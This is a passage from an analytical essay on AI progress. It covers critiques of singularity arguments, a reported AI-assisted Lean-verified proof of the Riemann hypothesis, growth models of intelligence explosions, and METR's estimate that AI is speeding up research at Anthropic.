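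The programmers Dreyfus criticised did get stuck roughly where he predicted. Neural networks avoided the obstacle because nobody has to write their rules. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the network's output fits the examples. Dreyfus saw that possibility in the 1980s, but doubted that a network without human needs and a human body would generalise as people do. Yet systems trained mostly on text now translate everyday language very well. In an example from Müller, the American military research agency DARPA proposed autonomous vehicles for reconnaissance and attack in 1983. Dreyfus and two co-authors dismissed the idea as fantasy, but such weapons now exist, at least for easily identified targets such as tanks and ships. Dreyfus was right that hand-written rules would fall short, but he underestimated what machines could do. His argument holds up best for manual skills, since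 people have written down so little about how they perform them.

### Floridi's two churches

Floridi (2022), in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, says that both sides of this debate are arguing from faith. He had already mocked the two "churches" in *Singularitarians, atheists, and why the problem with artificial intelligence is H.A.L* (2015). He ascribes three dogmas to the Church of Singularitarians:

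1. Some form of artificial ultraintelligence is likely, or at least not impossible, in the foreseeable future.
2. Humanity runs a major risk of falling under its domination.
3. The present generation has a primary responsibility to prevent the singularity or make it benign.

The other church, the "AItheists", holds that AI is just computers, that computers are just Turing machines (the standard abstract model of computation), and that Turing machines only shuffle symbols, so they cannot think, know or be conscious. Floridi says its members conclude that there is no genuine AI and hence nothing to worry about.

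Floridi argues that believers in the singularity rely too heavily on the claim that it "could" happen. Ultraintelligence involves no contradiction, but neither does a china teapot in orbit around the sun, Bertrand Russell's example of a claim that nobody should believe even though nobody can disprove it. Floridi thinks the singularity is possible only in the way that a calculation longer than the life of the universe is possible. He also argues that disbelievers miss a real revolution, because machines with no more intelligence than an abacus now act successfully in the world. They can do so partly because people have "enveloped" the world in sensors, data and software, which suit it to machines much as a kitchen suits a dishwasher. A dishwasher cleans plates without washing them as a person does. Floridi thinks the program AlphaGo beat the world's best Go player in a similarly unintelligent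 way, by using a database of some 30 million moves and thousands of games against itself.

Floridi's portrait of the believers is exaggerated but partly accurate. The second dogma fits Bostrom and Yudkowsky but not Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with their machines. Floridi also says the view cannot be refuted and complains that its adherents choose dates they won't live to see. Yet Kurzweil predicts human-level AI by 2029, when he will be eighty-one, and several of his earlier forecasts have already publicly failed. Floridi himself accepts the "not impossible" half of the first dogma.

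Floridi is less fair to the disbelievers, whom he calls AItheists. The creed he attributes to them resembles Searle's argument, but Searle first drew a conclusion about understanding from that argument, and drew one about danger only much later. Floridi also cites Dreyfus's books as AItheist works, but Dreyfus's objection had little to do with symbols lacking meaning. Even so, Floridi borrows what he believes is Dreyfus's best line against the believers, that climbing a tree is not the first step towards the moon.

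Floridi is closer to the sceptics than to the Singularitarians. He too says that nobody can explain how an intelligent being might emerge from a Turing machine, and he puts the intelligence of present and foreseeable machines at zero. But he adds that they can outperform people anyway, which undermines his reassurance. Good's argument requires only a machine that designs machines better than people do. If a machine can do that without intelligence, it doesn't matter to the argument that the machine is, in Floridi's phrase, "no cleverer than a toaster".

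Some of Floridi's evidence is now out of date. In 2022 he wrote that no AI had passed the Turing test, in which a judge questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2025 the researchers Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a human persona, as the human 73% of the time. This result contradicts Floridi's claim that programs always fail the test using the same tricks from the 1960s, though it is compatible with his view that passing is necessary but not sufficient for intelligence.

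### Whether intelligence is a single scale

Popular accounts of superintelligence often place minds on a single scale, with a mouse near the bottom, Einstein somewhat higher and a machine far above both. Pinker objects that intelligence is a collection of devices for solving particular kinds of problem, and that knowledge still has to come from dealing with the world one problem at a time. Chollet argued in 2017 that every mind, including the human mind, is specialised for its surroundings. Müller complains that Kurzweil and Bostrom treat intelligence as one-dimensional without discussing it at any length. This is slightly unfair to Bostrom, who distinguishes between minds that are faster than ours, minds that are better, and large groups of minds working together.

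Minds can't all be ranked on a single line of intelligence. That would require a total order, in which, of any two minds, one is at least as intelligent as the other. A pocket calculator is better than a child at long division and worse at almost everything outside arithmetic, and no fact about the two determines which is more intelligent overall.

But a comparison doesn't need an overall score. If A does at least as well as B on every task and better on at least one, A is ahead however the tasks are weighted. Superintelligence requires a wide lead on almost all intellectual tasks, and researchers can check a list of tasks one at a time. Chalmers also restated the singularity argument so that it needs only some particular ability that can be used to increase itself, not general intelligence. Whether that feedback is strong enough is a separate premise.

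What counts as "almost all" tasks depends on who writes the list, and a list of mathematics problems favours different abilities from a list of household emergencies. Chollet also argued in 2019 that high scores may reflect practice, since a developer with enough training data can make a system skilled at nearly any fixed task. He proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a learner turns limited experience into new skills, and wrote a set of coloured-grid puzzles, each with only a few examples. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved 87.5% of one test set, using an enormous amount of computing, and he and his colleagues released harder puzzles. By his standard, a model that has to be trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime still looks inefficient, however much it can do afterwards.

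### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it with an imaginary lottery in which each number x has a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. The lottery would give about 78,630 primes below a million, a gap of about 130 from the true count of 78,498. The hypothesis is that the gap up to n never grows much faster than √n, which is 1,000 for a million. In Riemann's own terms, every "nontrivial" zero of the zeta function lies on one vertical line.

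AI had been getting closer to resolving the Riemann hypothesis during 2026. Anthropic asked an internal version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. The model failed, but Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that it improved a lower bound in a related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic called this an unintended by-product and did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof. On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof that the zeros lie at most 3/8 from the line, which limits the gap to roughly n^(7/8). For n = 10¹⁶, that is about 10¹⁴, compared with about 10⁸ if the full hypothesis is true.

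*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a timeline in which Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, took up an idea from OpenAI's October release and had a proof of the hypothesis by 16 November. The argument builds on one that Sergei Stepanov found around 1969 for an easier version of the problem, about counting points on curves. Stepanov built a polynomial that vanishes repeatedly at each point he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes m times at each point, there can be at most d/m points. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros with derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative.

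Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified "toy" setting and steered Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there they arrived at chains of theta lifts. A theta lift turns a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another, and each link in the chain stood in for a repeated zero. To count primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain about √X links long. Alpöge thought this step would make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", in areas of mathematics where he had little mastery. They also translated the argument into Lean, a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a program can check each step.

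He announced the result on 20 November and released only the Lean code, about 17 million lines. The written version was more than 250,000 pages long, and its first theorem began with the statement that a number other than one half must be either larger or smaller than one half.

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds. Experts had checked that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem matches the formal statement exactly. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof, and two of these checkers come with proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one. Their agreement answers Aaronson's worry that past bugs in Lean had let through proofs of 0 = 1. The number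 theorist Michael Rubinstein checked all 175,187 files himself and found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, which also passed Rubinstein's checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

### How much the mathematics proves

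Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, credits the proof to "judicious and patient prompting". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, describes it as a deep collaboration that current AI could not have managed alone. Alpöge's account supports Marcus on the early stages but describes Claude as the stronger partner later. Generalising from Alpöge's role would be a mistake, though. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a report that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

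Another success came on 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem. The conjecture concerns two similar formulas. The determinant of an n×n table of numbers adds up a long list of products, some with minus signs, and the permanent adds up the same products with only plus signs. Computers calculate determinants quickly, but Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof shows the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c, which eventually exceeds every fixed power of n.

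Marcus's better argument concerns the proof checker, Lean. Hundreds if not thousands of people spent years building Lean and its library of over two million lines, and medicine and business lack such a resource. In Floridi's terms, mathematicians had enveloped their subject. Aaronson noted on 20 November that several AI results without Lean certificates had needed retracting, but no results with certificates had. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which changed little outside chess. The comparison fits Lean better than it fits Claude, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and letters.

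The ability is uneven. OpenAI's October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, found the paper unreadable without AI help and its citations often irrelevant, according to *The Mathocalypse* (2026) by her husband, Scott Aaronson. The system could not write up its proof as well as a decent graduate student. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within forty days at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. People also forecast poorly. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of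 the year.

These results refute the idea that computers can only retrieve information and perform routine tasks, because no database held a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They also meet Floridi's challenge to show something in computer science that makes ultraintelligence even remotely plausible, although they fall well short of showing that it is near. Floridi may still call this agency without intelligence, but that description is no longer reassuring if it includes solving the most famous problem in mathematics.

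The proof leaves Searle's argument intact, because he granted in 1980 that a machine could produce perfect output. A valid proof is such output, and it is no evidence either way on whether Claude understands or is conscious. For now, mathematicians are themselves in the position of the person in Searle's Chinese room. They can confirm every step by rule, but "we don't even know why the theorem is true", as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says in a remark quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026). Rubinstein's working guide, 265 pages long in its second draft, still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof ought to give people insight they can share. That is a good account of what mathematicians want, but the theorem is true with or without that insight, which may come later. Human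 experts have already unpacked OpenAI's October result on the zeros, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

Pinker and Chollet, who objected to ranking intelligence on a single scale, were right that a machine can far surpass people at some tasks and do poorly at others. Williams thinks we may end up with models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. The importance of such uneven ability depends on which tasks the machines do well. In a reaction that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky says that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he says includes building better AI.

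## The argument that self-improving AI leads to an intelligence explosion

The third singularitarian claim is that once AI can build better AI, improvements will come faster and faster, in an intelligence explosion. A machine that outdid every human researcher wouldn't necessarily cause one, because each improvement might be harder to make than the last, and progress would then slow down.

### Good's inference and Chalmers's premises

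I. J. Good argued that once a machine could design better machines than people can, "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". But the ability to design better machines doesn't determine how much better each new machine would be, or how long it would take to design. If the first machine is one unit better than the best human designer, the next adds half a unit, the one after that a quarter, and so on, then every machine designs a better one but the total gain never reaches two units. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to Good's "unquestionably" on similar grounds. Even after machines take over all the research, they argue, diminishing returns or a bottleneck (a necessary step that does not speed up) could prevent an explosion.

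The philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out more carefully in 2010. He used "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
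3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create better ones, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

To support the third premise, which introduces the explosion, Chalmers proposed the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is at least 10% better than its designers, the twenty-fifth is more than ten times as good as the people who started the process, and the seventy-third more than a thousand times. The thesis doesn't specify how long a generation takes. If every generation took a year, the growth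 would still be exponential. In *The Singularity*, his reply to twenty-six commentaries, Chalmers (2012) defines an explosion as a "rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence" through successive generations, which leaves open whether the generations get shorter.

To support proportionality, Chalmers suggested that Alan Turing's capacity for design was only a little greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The example also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms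 of design ability alone, but Turing's computers had no ability to design anything. Thorstad is right about this example, because one success can't show that proportionality would hold for seventy generations.

### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom offered a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. If a laboratory doubles its staff but the next unit takes twice as much effort, the system improves at the same rate as before.

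At first, all of the optimisation power comes from people. Later the machine also contributes, and Bostrom assumes that its contribution is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. To get faster growth, he also assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that each further unit of intelligence is easier to add. The machine's contribution to the growth rate is then proportional to I², so growth is hyperbolic and intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date.

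In Bostrom's example, human developers working alone at a constant level would double the machine's intelligence every eighteen months. Let I be the machine's intelligence, set to 1 when the machine contributes exactly as much to its improvement as the developers do. Then dI/dt = kI(1 + I), where k is ln 2 divided by eighteen months. In this model, intelligence doubles 7.5 months after that point, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before eighteen months, and becomes infinite at eighteen.

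The argument depends on recalcitrance falling, which Bostrom inferred from Moore's law and advances in software. He reasoned that if constant effort had produced steady doubling, recalcitrance must have been falling as 1/I. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant. The research needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and he concludes that hardware became more recalcitrant.

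That conclusion confuses the effort needed for each doubling, which rose, with Bostrom's recalcitrance, which is the effort needed for each additional unit. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-millionfold over those years, so an extra transistor took far less research at the end than at the start. Thorstad's own figures imply that recalcitrance fell only somewhat more slowly than 1/I, which still gives hyperbolic growth in Bostrom's formula. Thorstad also makes a better objection, that more transistors are not the same as more intelligence.

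Bostrom gave other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers might simplify a computer emulation of a brain, feed a machine the whole Library of Congress, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad finds these early gains plausible but sees no reason for them to continue through many rounds of self-improvement. Developers have since trained models on much of the internet, which helped enormously, and they now worry about running out of text. Bostrom also suggested that a single clever insight might be all that separates existing programs from superintelligence. Thorstad says, with good reason, that this merely restates the hope.

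### A simple growth model

Economists describe the same contest between growing effort and growing difficulty, starting from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. The philosopher Toby Ord explains the model's use for AI in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI.

Let A be the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research labour it supplies from a given stock of chips. Let L be the total research labour and C the stock of chips. Jones's equation is

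dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant. Once AI does all the research, L = C × A. Substituting this, holding C fixed and dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate:

(1/A) dA/dt = cA^(λ−β)

Here λ measures the returns to research effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate work and get in each other's way. The other exponent, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A makes the next advance about 1.3 times as hard. The larger workforce more than makes up for this, so the pace of progress rises by about 15%. Each doubling therefore takes about 0.87 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings take about 7.7 times as long as the first, or 1/(1 − 0.87).

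Swapping the two values makes each doubling take 1.15 times as long as the last, so AI keeps improving without limit but no explosion follows.

| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year | Date at which growth becomes infinite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 years | Never |
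| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.15 | 20 years | Never |

Ten doublings make about a thousandfold increase. Even in the explosive case, they take nearly six years if the first takes a year. If the first takes two months, they take just under a year, so a prediction of an explosion within months depends on a fast start as well as favourable exponents.

Researchers often combine the exponents into a single number, r = λ/β, which is roughly how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. An explosion needs r above 1, and in the table it is 1.5, 1 and 0.67. For Moore's law, Thorstad's chip figures imply an r of about 5. For AI software, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Their central values for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed at those levels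 and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The estimates are uncertain, and the lowest is close enough to 1 that a modest error would change the conclusion.

### What the model leaves out

The model holds the stock of chips fixed and assumes that AI already does all of the research. It leaves out data, experiments that need more computing power, and tasks that machines can't yet do. It also keeps λ and β constant, although researchers have measured them only over the range of AI progress so far.

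The simple model also assumes that a rise in A gives a laboratory more or faster copies of the same researcher, without making any of them cleverer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Because this is implausible, the paper separates AI's efficiency on the tasks it can do from its capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Leaving out capability might favour either side of the argument. An AI stuck at the level of a student would gain little from numbers, while one that kept getting more capable could progress faster than the model predicts. Because of this second possibility, Ord regards the model as something like a lower bound on the speed of progress.

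Ord's main objection is that the equation above lets improvements feed back at every instant, whereas a real AI system has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can help build the next. He calls the time this takes the generation time. If generations can never be shorter than some minimum, only finitely many fit into any finite period, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity. For a true mathematical singularity, generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on shrink fast enough, because they never total more than two years, but the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit.

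Training runs for the largest models can take three months or more. With a minimum of three months, there could be at most four generations a year. If each generation multiplied ability by 1.5, ability would grow about fivefold in a year. But if each added the square of its current ability, starting at 1, the sequence would be 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. That sequence has no singularity, but an 1,806-fold increase in a year would still alarm the people living through it.

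Ord expects a less extreme course, in which the growth rate climbs as machines replace people in the research, settles at a much higher level once the time between generations cannot get any shorter, and eventually declines as AI approaches some ceiling. Because the steps come faster and faster during the climb, this is still an intelligence explosion in the sense used here. It would also end, perhaps well below any ultimate limit on intelligence, if the chips, the data or the type of neural network reached their limits first.

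### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad is willing to suppose that machines may come close to human intelligence. His five objections are to a strong version of the intelligence explosion claim, in which machine intelligence then keeps growing exponentially or hyperbolically until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

He says first that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and found that the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The population on that day was about 8.3 billion, and its growth had slowed decades before.

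In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson reply partly by dividing the hypothesis into a weak and a strong version. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. The growth model also provides a reply, since acceleration only requires λ to exceed β slightly and is therefore no more unusual than deceleration. Thorstad's demand for evidence is still fair when applied to how long the acceleration would last, because nobody has data from the superhuman range, where λ and β matter most.

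Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the slow fish in the shallows first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. In the 2000s, it produced less than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Artificial researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems being studied.

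Believers accept nearly all of this, which is why the model includes β. They reply that AI differs from drugs or wheat because each improvement in AI enlarges the workforce looking for the next one. The decline in research productivity therefore can't settle the question unless it is compared with the growth in research labour. Thorstad anticipates the reply that AI researchers have special talents, but he doesn't make this comparison. The estimates of r are based on it, and they narrowly favour the believers.

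Physical limits are another of his reasons for doubt. The smallest parts of modern transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if too much power goes through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Forethought focuses on software partly for this reason, because a better training method can run on existing chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI system from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That reduction came from better methods and did not require smaller transistors. Software must also have limits, but no one knows how far off they are.

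Thorstad then questions how much these gains increase intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, the use of computing power grew exponentially, but performance improved only linearly.

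Ord's reply uses chess to show that whether progress looks linear or exponential can depend on the scale. Players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, a logarithmic scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 50 points a year therefore raises its odds against a fixed opponent by a third every year. Its progress is linear in Elo and exponential in odds, and it isn't obvious which one measures skill. The choice doesn't affect whether a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date, because a number and its logarithm grow without limit together.

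Some measures of performance can go to infinity while a program's abilities barely change. As a program approaches perfect accuracy on a set of tasks, the average time between its mistakes goes to infinity, but its success rate only rises to 100%, and it may still be hopeless at everything else. Thorstad is right to ask proponents which quantity is supposed to explode and what a machine could do with more of it. For this argument, the relevant quantity is the rate at which AI makes further advances in AI. Chess ratings and transistor counts are poor evidence for or against an explosion in that rate.

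### Bottlenecks and computing power

Thorstad's remaining objection, about bottlenecks, causes the most trouble for the believers. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and 10 of them go on work that nothing can speed up. If AI does the rest ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, so the whole is 5.3 times as fast. If AI does the rest a hundred times as fast, it takes just under 11 days. With infinitely fast AI it would still take 10. In general, if a fraction s of the work can't be speeded up and the rest goes k times as fast, the overall speed-up is

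1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

which can never exceed 1/s. A tenth of the work therefore limits the whole to ten times its original speed, however clever the machines become.

One reply is that the fraction of tasks that are hard to automate may shrink. Cutting it from a tenth to a hundredth raises the limit on the speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold, and Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research produces an explosion despite bottlenecks. But the fraction would have to keep shrinking, and Chan and colleagues concede that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. Another reply is that a tenfold limit offers no protection because, as Ord points out, it would still allow a decade of progress every year.

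Computing power is the best-studied possible bottleneck. AI companies test new ideas by training models, which requires chips. If a laboratory had a million artificial researchers but no more chips than before, most of them might be left waiting to run experiments. Economists ask whether researchers and computing power are substitutes, so that choosing experiments better can make up for running fewer, or complements, so that more of one is of little use without more of the other. If they are strong complements, a software explosion would soon stall.

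Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this with data from AI companies, and their result depended on how they defined an experiment. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, better software lets them run more experiments on the same chips. But if a useful experiment has to be a constant fraction of the size of the largest training run, the computing power it needs grows as fast as those runs do. Under that assumption, the limited evidence suggests that no software explosion is possible.

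Chan and colleagues leave the dispute open. They accept that small experiments may reveal little about very large models, but note that researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small ones and might learn to do it better. The group of twenty-two includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, so the admission about small experiments doesn't come from sceptics. They are similarly undecided about whether data will be a limit. A shortage of human text may matter less for AI research than for biology, because AI can test changes to its own code quickly, while biology depends on slow feedback from the physical world.

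### Whether the condition holds now

Cunningham and colleagues propose a way to check the argument against present conditions. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. This requires a 1% rise in the efficiency of algorithms to raise the rate of further progress by more than 1%. That increase, in percent, is the sum of two effects. The first is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which diminishing returns keep below 1. The second comes from AI itself, as better algorithms make a more capable model, which helps to find better algorithms. In the simple model above, the two effects are 1 − β and λ, so the condition is again that λ exceeds β.

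They estimate that a self-sustaining acceleration would require each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual figure since coding agents came into use is 9%, which would mean the acceleration hasn't begun. But they stress that both numbers are very uncertain and that the 9% appears to be rising. They also warn that AI might improve rapidly at the narrow tasks of AI research without getting much better at the broad range of work people pay for.

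*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) analyzes the same balance much as epidemiologists analyze an infection, which spreads if each case causes more than one other. If the feedback is stronger than the rise in difficulty, gains grow from one development cycle to the next. Otherwise they fade. The threshold needn't coincide with any particular level of ability. Companies that share their improvements can cross it together when none of them would cross it alone, so measurements inside one company might miss an acceleration across the industry.

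No single measurement can show how far the process would go, because both exponents may change as AI improves. Ord shows that a figure above 1 over a limited range is compatible with an explosion that ends soon afterwards. A figure below 1 today also doesn't rule out an explosion later.

### How much follows

The argument can have a strong or a weak conclusion. The strong one is that AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people within months. The weak one is that self-improvement will produce a jump large enough to matter for safety and too fast for people to adapt comfortably. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* finds the most extreme scenarios highly improbable after the recent criticism, but the weaker possibility credible. Definitions of an intelligence explosion also differ. Chan and colleagues define it as the compression of years of advances into months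 or less, whereas Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for growth that reaches infinity, so their papers can seem to disagree more than they do.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume that AI can fully automate AI research, then vary the initial speed-up, the returns to further research and the distance to the limits of software. They estimate a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. Many of their inputs are educated guesses. Tom Davidson also co-wrote *Rebooting the Singularity* and the paper by Chan and colleagues, so these works are not three independent judgements. Still, even Davidson, who takes the explosion seriously, thinks more than ten years of progress in one is unlikely.

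The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came four years after the release of ChatGPT. The same amount of AI progress within twelve months would be far smaller than the gap in intelligence between a mouse and a person, but it would leave regulators, employers and safety researchers very little time to respond. Thorstad's objections are much weaker against this possibility, because it doesn't require growth to continue through many orders of magnitude.

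It doesn't strictly need an explosion either. In the table's unfavourable case, where λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, each doubling takes longer than the last, and ten doublings take twenty years. If automation made research ten times as fast at the start, those ten doublings would take two years. Progress would slow from the first doubling but stay above its original pace for more than sixteen doublings.

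## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Most of the evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own development used to come from public test scores, trials with programmers and companies' own statements. In August 2026 Anthropic opened its internal records to METR, which estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in pace. This estimate is the closest anyone has come to measuring the effect directly.

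### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

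On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

The published part of the case depends mainly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its usual form, the theory assumes that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ−b))), where a describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. This puts ability and difficulty on the same scale, so analysts can compare models that took different tests. Anthropic's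 own version, AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

To detect a change of pace, analysts fit two straight lines to the scores over time and divide the second slope by the first. METR got a ratio of 1.9 for the period since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was only 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

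Including unreleased models makes a large difference to estimates of the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that results from the public models alone could reflect a single jump with Mythos, the family above Anthropic's Opus models, and no other change of pace. He thinks the internal models rule that out. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted the data well. Progress is faster on either reading, but a jump might not happen again.

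Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz infers that METR saw a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and left researchers at both organisations very uncertain.

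### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably influenced the first burst in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change.

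*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024 and still adds to, offers a rival explanation. In 2024, the scores of OpenAI's models on the public index began to rise about twice as fast. The change coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by rewarding correct answers until the models learn to work through problems in steps. Nobody credited coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models did not speed up in this way until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also doubled. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. The industry's best models have not improved at four times the original pace, as they would have if the two doublings had compounded.

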